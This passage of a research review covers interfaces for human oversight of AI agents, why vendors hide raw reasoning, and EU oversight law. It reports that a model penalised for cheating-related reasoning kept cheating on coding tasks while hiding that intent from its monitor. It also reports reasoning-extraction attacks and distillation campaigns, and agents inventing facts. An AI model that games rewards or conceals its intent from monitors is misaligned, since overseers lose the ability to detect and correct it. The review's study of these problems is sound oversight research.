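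Sixteen people used both Pista and a similarly capable agent without these features. With Pista, they found errors that, in the researchers' judgment, a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. They also understood the results better and felt they had helped write them. A mistake in one formula can be hard to see in a total calculated several steps later, so people plausibly find it more easily when it first appears. Feeling like a co-author is less clearly an advantage, because people may be less critical of work they consider partly their own.

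In an earlier trial with eight people, many small steps felt tedious and interrupted the work, while large ones were hard to check. Five people were reluctant to make corrections because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps. People who can't undo an intervention may let a doubtful step pass, so Pista keeps the original version. Spreadsheets suit this approach because the agent can wait indefinitely and the user can restore old values. A short study can't rule out that someone who used Pista every day might start clicking through its pauses, as Claude Code's users do with prompts.

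Following an agent live can remind users of preferences they left out, a benefit that has little to do with errors. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports that people often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. A list of the agent's actions would be enough for this, since the brand appears in the product name.

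### Recognizing a trap on a web page

Sometimes the danger comes from a website's dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with 16 dark patterns and asked 22 people to do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Participants saw Operator's plan as text beside a view of the browser.

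People avoided the manipulation in 72% of cases alone and 85% with Operator, averaging the paper's rates for the 16 patterns. Oversight made the result better for ten patterns, worse for two, and no different for four. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, but its table does not support that number.)

Much of the success may belong to Operator. In a previous test without human supervision, it had avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five are where a person's judgment mattered most:

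| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

On average, people avoided these five patterns 33% of the time alone and 54% of the time with Operator. So oversight helped, but people using Operator still fell for the trick nearly half the time. Only about 11 people saw each pattern in each condition, so the rates for individual patterns are rough.

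Part of the gain came from general caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This let them avoid the manipulation without spotting it. All 16 pages contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how often the same caution would have stopped a harmless task.

Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of responses when they watched the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One participant said of the agent's choice of product, "I did not even see other ones." A family following an agent's reasoning about annual passes may likewise overlook a cheaper ticket elsewhere on the page.

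Participants in Tang and colleagues' study watched recordings of Operator and could pause them at any time. They had no deadline for stopping an action, and failing to stop one had no consequences. With a live agent, they would have had less time and would probably have caught fewer problems.

### Does reasoning help someone supervising a live agent?

No published experiment appears to have compared how many harmful actions separate groups of users stop when shown a live agent's raw reasoning, a summary of it, or neither. The studies above vary plans, pauses and approvals, often with some reasoning on screen throughout.

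Among studies of current agents, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) comes closest to testing whether seeing an agent's reasoning helps users stop it before it does harm, but its participants designed their own displays, so it is not a controlled comparison. Participants watched the agent attentively, yet seven lost track of whether it was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. Hiding its reasoning, its descriptions of actions or its activity on the page made this worse. Someone who thinks an agent is waiting when it is about to make a payment will not know to stop it, so even a one-line status could help.

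Most participants relied mainly on the reasoning to follow what the agent was doing. Two of them saw reasoning in which the agent had made things up, and another thought the reasoning lacked detail. One mistook technical text describing the web page for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an older experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory that varied how much of a software agent's reasoning different groups saw. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while the agent recommended route changes, some of them wrong. The researchers measured complacency partly by how often participants accepted a wrong recommendation.

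In the first experiment, people had information only about the convoy's current route, and those who could see the agent's reasoning were less complacent. But adding further information that was open to interpretation made people more complacent again, and they performed worse and were worse at judging when to trust the agent. If this carries over to language models, a short, clear summary could help a supervisor more than raw reasoning that is long and full of hesitations.

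In the second experiment, people also had information about the route the agent was proposing, and seeing its reasoning had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. This may mean that reasoning helps mainly when people lack the evidence to judge a recommendation. However, the convoy agent gave short, prepared messages and waited for a decision at each point. People supervising a current agent may have to find the decision point themselves while the text is still appearing.

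## Displays designed to help people find errors

Plain reasoning text leaves most of the checking to readers, who have to find the line that matters, remember the facts it should match, and decide whether to doubt it. Some redesigned displays reduce this work by rearranging the reasoning or by presenting arguments both for and against the answer. Others show the same content but delay the AI's answer so that people think about the problem first.

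### Reasoning as steps, code or a graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school math problems. One problem was to find the floor area of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each student saw ten solutions, all in the same format, nine of which contained a planted error. For each solution, the student said whether it was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

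One group read the reasoning as ordinary text. The other three groups saw the question and a summary of its numbers on the left of the screen and the reasoning on the right, with each quantity in the same color wherever it appeared. One of these groups saw the same text one step at a time, another saw code-like lines that set and update variables, and the third saw a graph. In the graph, boxes contain the known numbers, intermediate values and result, and lines represent the calculations that connect them. A reader checking the width of the bathroom can see the 10 tiles and the six inches that produced it without searching for them or remembering them.

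| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. They share the summary, the colors and the side-by-side layout, so those features may matter more than the graph.

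The first column is hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The interactive formats could therefore have raised scores merely by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one sound solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The second column is better evidence because students can't identify the wrong step through suspicion alone. On that measure, the graph group scored 19 points higher than the text group.

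Students took no longer with the interactive formats, and the small time savings in the table could be due to chance. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, which suggests a copying error, but separate comparisons support the results for accuracy and finding the wrong step. Only 57% of people who used the code-like version were neutral or positive about its step-by-step presentation, compared with 97% for the graph.

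In the experiment, a language model made these displays from solutions whose errors were already labeled, so the displays kept the errors. A product would not have those labels, so its model could drop a mistake or correct it without telling the user, just as a summarizing model can.

### Plans and sub-problems

More structure does not always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six styles and planted errors in some of the solutions. Fifty participants, recruited in university classes, looked for errors in all six styles and later said which style had helped them most overall. Five saw no difference among the styles.

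| Style of reasoning | Flawed solutions flagged | Right step named, when people named one | False alarms | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Sub-problems solved in order | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
| Template from earlier problems | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |
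| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and sub-problems but verify better with plain steps. Their detection rates don't show that advantage for plain steps. People flagged at least 92% of flawed solutions in every style, and the rate was marginally lowest for plain steps. These rates include people who answered that they could not determine where the error was.

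People located errors most often when shown plain steps. They traced 21 of the 24 flawed solutions to the right step with plain steps and 12 of 24 with a plan, a difference too large to attribute easily to chance. The difference between plain steps and sub-problems is much less certain, as are the differences in false alarms, which are based on only two cases against five.

Participants also only slightly preferred structure, with 13 votes for plans and 11 for plain steps. The preference was clearer when they were asked which display best helped them evaluate a solution critically. Sixteen chose sub-problems and only six chose plain steps, although sub-problems had the highest false alarm rate. Participants also said that, before a real decision, they would be less likely to verify a solution shown with a plan than a direct answer, so plans may make people less inclined to check.

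Lim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues can both be right, because their studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues changed the layout of the reasoning but kept its content the same. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each style, so the reasoning differed too. A plan adds text for the reader to compare with the calculation below it, while a summary of the question's numbers lets the reader check the calculation against those numbers.

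The studies could also detect different effects. Lim and colleagues showed each person the same problem in all six styles, with some versions sound and others flawed, so people could have noticed a number that differed between versions in any style. This left little room for one style to beat another on detection. But their study included many sound solutions, so it could measure false alarms, which the math study could not. A format that only made people more suspicious would do well in the math study, but in this one it would raise the false alarm rate.

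### Arguing for and against the answer

Someone who reads only reasons to accept an answer may never think of a reason to reject it. A two-sided explanation addresses this by giving reasons for both. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and its one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

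Each group of 16 people saw something different alongside the claims. The columns split the results by whether the one-sided explanation reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
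| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better with arguments on both sides than with one argument for the wrong verdict. But they did worse with both sides when the AI was right, because they had to choose between a true argument and a false one. The exam study by Palod and colleagues shows a similar trade-off.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the share of claims on which it is right, the two displays produce equally many correct judgments when

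0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) = 0.73a + 0.56(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.6. With a more accurate AI, people judge more claims correctly using the one-sided explanation. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right and the same rates apply. The two-sided display would help its users catch 21 more of the 100 mistakes, and they would wrongly reject 126 more of the 900 correct outputs. Six extra false alarms for each extra catch might be acceptable before a nonrefundable payment, but hardly for a list of recipes.

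In two-sided explanations, the argument for the wrong verdict is sometimes obviously flawed. Arguing against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft, GPT-3.5 said that having 14 moons contradicted "more than 13". In about a quarter of their written comments on two-sided explanations, people said they adopted a verdict because both sides had ended up supporting it. A more capable model might argue the wrong side better and remove this clue.

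When the two sides disagree about a fact, a reader may have no way to choose between them. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. His rank was also given as third in the argument for the claim, but as fifth in the argument against it. A reader would have to know baseball or look up the ranking to tell which is right.

Two-sided explanations also did no better than the Wikipedia passages. Si and colleagues describe this as a comparison with a search engine, but people read ten paragraphs that software had selected instead of searching for themselves. Those paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for about four claims in five. People took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1.01 with a one-sided explanation.

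When the AI was wrong, people shown both the explanation and the passages were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people shown only the passages, although with groups of 16 this difference is weak evidence. People shown both also took slightly longer, so adding the explanation did not combine the advantages of the two displays. This suggests that showing an agent's confident account of its work next to the web page could undo some of the benefit of showing the page.

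### Certainty wording and the timing of the reasoning

If an AI stated when it was unsure, users could check those answers instead of checking everything. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested this with 68 people, who each received six answers to factual questions along with the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained a planted flaw. At the end, the AI either said it was confident in its reasoning, said it was unsure, or said nothing about its confidence.

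People accepted 96% of answers when the AI included a sentence expressing confidence, 84% when the sentence expressed doubt, and 91% when there was no such sentence. They accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those whose reasoning contained a factual error. Acceptance therefore fell by 12 percentage points when the AI sounded unsure rather than confident, compared with 8 points when its reasoning contained an error.

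Accepting fewer answers was not necessarily an improvement. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still concludes that it is not on the West Coast, so anyone who rejected the answer because of the flaw rejected a correct answer. If the other answers were also correct, the uncertain wording only raised mistaken rejections from 9% to 16%.

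The wording also gave no clue to whether the reasoning was sound, because each kind of sentence appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning. An agent could give more useful warnings by referring to specific events in the run. From "I could not find a youth price," the aquarium family would know what to look up, which they could not learn from "I am not fully sure."

Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. People accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when it appeared only if they clicked a button. These differences could be due to chance, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. In their comments, participants asked for a summary they could expand, which would at least reduce annoyance for people who don't want the detail.

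### Thinking before seeing the answer

Delays and buttons had more effect in an older experiment, where they hid the answer itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

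The ordinary displays showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one version added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Of the three forcing designs, one made people choose before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their choice, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient to remove.

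| Measure | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, and there was no significant difference among the three. But people without any AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that the forcing designs slightly lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%:

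(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate displays (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its display by customer satisfaction could easily pick the one with which users catch fewer mistakes.

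The benefit may also depend on the user. Buçinca and colleagues split people into two groups by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, both groups got better at finding the ingredient to remove. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy such thinking improved from 2% to 11%. Everyone else went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance.

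The button and the delay in Sun and colleagues' study may have had so little effect because the AI's answer was already on the screen. People waited only for the reasoning and could have made up their minds before it appeared. Many products also show the answer and put the reasoning behind a click, which saves space but gives users no reason to think for themselves. However, hiding the answer does not guarantee better results. In the logic-problem study, the group that had to click to see the answer scored lowest, though it also used a different model.

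### Which designs could work while an agent is running

None of these five experiments used an agent. The math, style and certainty studies used short solutions or answers with planted errors, and the meal study used a simulated AI with errors its designers had chosen. Only Si and colleagues tested people on mistakes a model had made on its own. In all five, people could take as long as they wanted, and nothing happened while they decided.

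The main obstacle for the graph is the time it takes to check. Students needed about 58 seconds to check a solution of four to seven steps, or 8 to 14 seconds per step. The browser-agent runs that Zhang and colleagues analyzed averaged about 12 steps, which would take between 100 and 180 seconds to check at that pace. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds. If the display showed only the quarter of steps that matter for checking the answer, 25 to 45 seconds might be enough, but software may not be able to identify those steps until the run is over.

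The contents of the boxes may matter even more. The math graph showed values, such as the width of the bathroom, while the flowchart that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested showed the agent's actions, and its users caught few errors. In a graph of values, the guessed youth price could appear as a box containing $25 with no line leading to a web page. The family might notice the missing line faster than they would notice a sentence in a long text. Nobody appears to have tested such a graph on an agent's guesses.

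Two-sided explanations and commit-first designs require the agent to pause for the user, as it does at an approval prompt before a payment. At that prompt, the agent could give its best reason not to buy the annual passes. Asking the family to work out the answer first would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but they could write down roughly what they expect to pay before they see the total. Like approval prompts, both designs would suit only a few irreversible actions.

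People who are made to stop and check may still check the wrong thing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* sometimes missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them, or saw evidence of a defect and misread it. A list of the agent's requirements and assumptions at least gives users specific things to check, and a product could add to it as the agent works.

Studies of other agent displays have mostly shown that people can find information faster. With *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long agent runs, eight people answered questions about a run in an average of 90 seconds each, compared with 145 using an existing dashboard. HANSEL, built by Zhang and colleagues, reopens the pages an agent relied on with its searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, the user can see this and correct the search on the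 page. HANSEL reduced time and effort on the tasks that the 14 participants completed correctly, but this does not show whether they caught more mistakes. HANSEL also finds only about 86% of the pages that matter.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a display for checking an agent while it works. Its system, TaskVM, shows three things next to the live application: what the user wants changed, what must stay the same and what the screen currently shows. For example, if a user postpones a meeting by a day, the calendar entry should change but a flight booking should not. The display also marks which actions the user can undo. The same model that runs the agent checks new screenshots, but it does so under separate instructions and without seeing the agent's reasoning, so the check does not depend on the agent's own report. The display could reveal unrequested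 changes that are easy to miss in a list of the agent's steps, but only if someone has specified what must stay the same.

Thirty-seven people used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat display while the same recorded agent runs played. They correctly answered 84.8% of questions about the state of the applications with TaskVM and 73.3% with chat, a difference that could be due to chance. Eleven people used the reset function in TaskVM, compared with two in the chat version. People took a median of 85 seconds to step in with TaskVM and 66 seconds with chat, which could also be a chance difference.

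However, users' trust in the agent rose from 4.36 to 5.54 out of 7, and they felt more in control. In a separate automated test, TaskVM fully completed 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent without it, and took 2.2 times as long. If TaskVM completed some of those tasks only because of the extra checking, part of the added trust is justified. But users who feel more in control and are no quicker to intervene could still fail to stop the agent before it makes a payment.

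## Why companies hide raw reasoning, and what users lose

Anyone who wants to build a graph of an agent's reasoning, or a list of its assumptions, needs the reasoning itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep it hidden for their main models. Vendors say hiding the reasoning stops competitors from copying their models, keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring, and protects people from private or harmful text.

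### Copying by competitors

In distillation, a company trains one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. The teacher works through thousands of problems, and training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If the text includes the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, the student can also learn intermediate steps that work on new problems.

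AI companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, distinguishes this from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) calls reasoning "a prime target" for adversarial distillation.

In 2024, OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding reasoning. Vendors now stress safety. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards," and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) has a section called "Why distillation is a safety issue". A vendor may train a model to refuse to attack a computer network and add filters that block such requests. If another model learns hacking skills by training on the first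 model's outputs, it gets none of those filters and may not learn to refuse. Its developer could add new safeguards but might not.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Based on evidence such as internet addresses and account data, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Three US agencies published a similar warning in September. That month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

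Hiding reasoning would not have stopped most of the activity Anthropic described. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and targeted Claude's coding and tool use, which customers must be able to see. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out, which produces an after-the-fact explanation. Developers can still train a student model on such text even if it doesn't match the original reasoning.

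### How much protection hiding the text gives

OpenAI tested whether a student model learns more from a teacher model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the results. The teacher, which was about as capable as Astra, did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of the student on the teacher's full reasoning and another on the summaries that users see. It then gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table shows their scores on two security tests, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

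| Test | Stage | Limit on the student's reasoning | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Highest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Highest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | Low | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Highest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Highest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

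The highest limit was about 520,000 weighted tokens, and the low one was about 16,000. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on full reasoning scored 8 to 10 points higher when the limit was high, but lower on ExploitBench when it was low. OpenAI concludes that protecting the full text limits how much ability a competitor can copy. The experiment supports this for long, difficult tasks, although it used only one student model and OpenAI plans to try others.

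OpenAI also tested how well it keeps the reasoning hidden. Six attacking models, adapting their tactics as they went, tried to extract reasoning about earlier questions in a conversation. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its launch defenses and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At the peak of the July campaign, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days. At the success rates for earlier questions, that many requests would have extracted about 8,640 pieces of reasoning from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. Both the model and the defenses changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

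In August 2026, Willison described how researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models using a method that no longer works.

But a competitor can also try to work out the reasoning from what every customer receives. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write plausible reasoning from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries, then trained a student model on the result. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the student scored 77.6%, compared with 56.8% for one trained directly on the answers and summaries. The other rows of the table show that the copying was less effective than this 21-point gap suggests. JEEBench contains problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

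| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from them with help from DeepSeek-R1 | 77.6% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 79.8% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning rebuilt with help from a much weaker model | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| The weaker model's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |

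Training on short answers made the student worse, so 56.8% is a low baseline. Compared with the untrained student, the rebuilt reasoning added about 6 points. A competitor could have done slightly better by using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which anyone can read, instead of GPT-5 mini's outputs. With the weaker helper, GPT-5 mini's outputs clearly helped, but the student ended up only 2 points above its original MATH500 score. Hiding reasoning therefore probably protects a vendor most when its model is well ahead of the open ones.

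Summaries also help others copy some of a model's ability, so a vendor that cared only about preventing copying would not show them. When Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the target and the weaker helper, the student scored 71.8% on MATH500 when trained on reasoning rebuilt from answers and summaries, and 66.4% when trained on reasoning rebuilt from answers alone.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a serious competitor would use reinforcement learning after distillation. They had a weak model expand summaries into longer reasoning and trained a small student on the result. Before reinforcement learning, this student did worse than one trained on full reasoning, but afterwards the two did about equally well in tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

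This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but the experiments differed. OpenAI's student model learned from the summaries as users see them, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries first, as a competitor could. But Javaheri and colleagues used only mathematics problems and student models with at most 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Long security tasks may depend on details that a summary leaves out and expansion can't restore.

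Competitors may be able to work around hidden reasoning, because an invented version that reaches the right answer can train a student model as well as the teacher model's actual reasoning. The aquarium family has no such substitute, because an invented version would not show them that the agent guessed the youth price.

### Keeping the reasoning honest for monitoring

OpenAI's other main argument from 2024, which Willison quotes, was that it wanted the option of checking the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating the user. For that to work, it wrote, "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought." Reasoning without this training can contain offensive or alarming text, and OpenAI did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users".

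The argument assumes that a company showing its models' reasoning would want to make it presentable. If the company trained a model to do this, the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see.

OpenAI found evidence for this danger in 2025 while studying a model that cheated on coding tasks. The researchers penalized the model during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A little of this training helped. With more of it, the model still cheated in many cases but stopped writing about its intention to cheat, so the monitor missed it.

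That experiment penalized the model for planning to cheat. Training a model not to swear in its reasoning might do less damage, but the experiment doesn't settle that. Still, the result gives vendors a good reason not to train the reasoning in such ways, whether or not they display it.

Displaying text doesn't change the model that wrote it, so a vendor could leave a model's reasoning untrained and still show it to users with a warning. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose reasoning anyone can read, it said it had not directly supervised that reasoning in training. It advised developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to their users.

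Showing users the raw reasoning could still expose it to training pressure indirectly. Users might give a response a thumbs down because its reasoning looks clumsy, and if the vendor trains on those ratings, the model may learn to write reasoning that people like. A vendor could avoid this by not training on ratings from people who saw the raw reasoning, but it would have to keep that rule even when the ratings were valuable.

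Summaries offer another way out, because a vendor can train the summarizing model to be polite without touching the model that does the reasoning.

Monitoring by the vendor also protects users to some extent. If a monitor stops an agent from deceiving its user, the user benefits without reading anything, though the monitor probably wouldn't flag an honest guess about a ticket price. OpenAI has written that such monitoring may break down in future models. If it does, vendors will have less reason to protect the reasoning text for monitoring, though by then the text may also be less useful to users.

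### Private and harmful text

Raw reasoning can repeat almost anything the model has read. Zhang and colleagues list developers' confidential instructions, hidden safety policies and private details from the conversation as examples. Javaheri and colleagues cite reports that showing summaries of the reasoning stops models from revealing passwords and access keys memorized in training.

Whether it makes sense to hide the reasoning depends on whose information it contains. If the aquarium agent reads the family's email and repeats a note from the children's school in its reasoning, showing this to the parents reveals nothing new. But a shop's customer service agent might compare a complaint with another customer's records. The shop can reasonably hide that reasoning from the person complaining, but the other customer's privacy gives the model's vendor no reason to hide it from the shop, which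 already has the complaint and the records.

Anthropic writes in *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, that its reasoning blocks "can contain private information". On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This protects customers who share a record of a conversation, because the reasoning stays encrypted even if someone else gets the file. But encryption also prevents customers from seeing what private details the reasoning contains, so they can't delete them before sharing it.

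Harmful content is a stronger reason for some filtering. A model might work through how to make a poison before deciding not to explain it, which would leave the dangerous information in its reasoning. OpenAI similarly warned that gpt-oss's reasoning may include information the model was told to keep out of its answer. Still, filters can remove a dangerous passage and leave the rest, and they would need to remove very little of the reasoning behind a ticket comparison.

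Some users suspect embarrassment plays a part. In a June 2026 Hacker News discussion, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, one commenter assumed people would be "alarmed" if they saw the real reasoning. Another wondered whether Anthropic was guarding against distillation or avoiding responsibility for text nobody had checked. These are guesses by outsiders, but OpenAI was reluctant to display "unaligned" reasoning in 2024, which gives the second commenter's guess some support.

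### What developers and customers lose

Developers use an agent's reasoning to find out why it went wrong and to correct its instructions. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the first sign of trouble in an automated process often appears in the reasoning. If the reasoning is hidden, a faulty agent may run longer before anyone notices, and the developer may have to clean up after a destructive action they could have stopped.

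O'Shei gives no figures, but the claim fits the desktop-agent runs that Kumar and colleagues analyzed. In those runs, the reasoning often showed problems that the final report left out. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely looked at reasoning, but a developer could use software to search it for warning phrases, or read it only after a failure.

O’Shei also objects that customers pay for text they can't see. The amounts can be a large part of the bill. Zhang and colleagues paid $70.13 to run 10,000 problems through GPT-5 mini, which generated about 3,218 tokens of reasoning on each. At its price of $2 per million output tokens, the reasoning alone cost about:

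10,000 × 3,218 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $64

That is roughly 92% of the total. Customers do get something for the money, because the reasoning improves the answers. But they can't tell whether the model used those tokens to make progress on the problem or just repeated itself. A developer who could see the repetition might reduce the cost by rewriting the request.

Some Google AI Studio users also protested when they lost the raw text. Many complaints come from developers, who are more likely than other customers to write about an API change, so these complaints are weak evidence of what ordinary users want.

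The defenses against copying also create problems for developers. Agents on long tasks often need a shorter record of their earlier steps, and developers commonly replace old messages with a summary. But attackers have changed earlier messages to get at hidden reasoning, so OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict such changes. 日本時事新聞 reports that if a developer changes earlier messages, OpenAI's newest models lose the hidden reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. With Anthropic's newest models, the request fails unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. Both companies offer tools for shortening a conversation safely, so the extra work for developers is partly a one-time rewrite.

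Filters can also stop legitimate requests. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new filters and other measures had cut the reasoning people extracted from its platform by at least 90%. It said it mistakenly blocked under 0.1% of legitimate requests, and acknowledged that it charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's November report gives no such error rate.

The most serious loss comes after an agent has done harm. Suppose it buys the aquarium family nonrefundable passes because of the youth price it guessed, and the family complains. If the vendor still has the raw reasoning, it can read the line where the agent made up the price. The family gets only the summary, which may not mention the guess, even though the line itself might be stored in encrypted form on their own computer. The vendor, which has an interest in avoiding blame, would then control the best record of what happened.

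### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems that employers use to select job applicants or that banks use to assess credit, but would not normally include one that buys aquarium tickets.

The people overseeing such a system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

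- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behavior
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't require companies to show raw reasoning, and it doesn't mention reasoning text. Its most relevant part, on interpreting output, refers to the interpretation tools and methods available. A company could argue that a summary, an action log or a view of the source pages meets that requirement better than thousands of words of reasoning. The duty to guard against overreliance could also be a reason not to use a display that makes people more likely to accept wrong answers.

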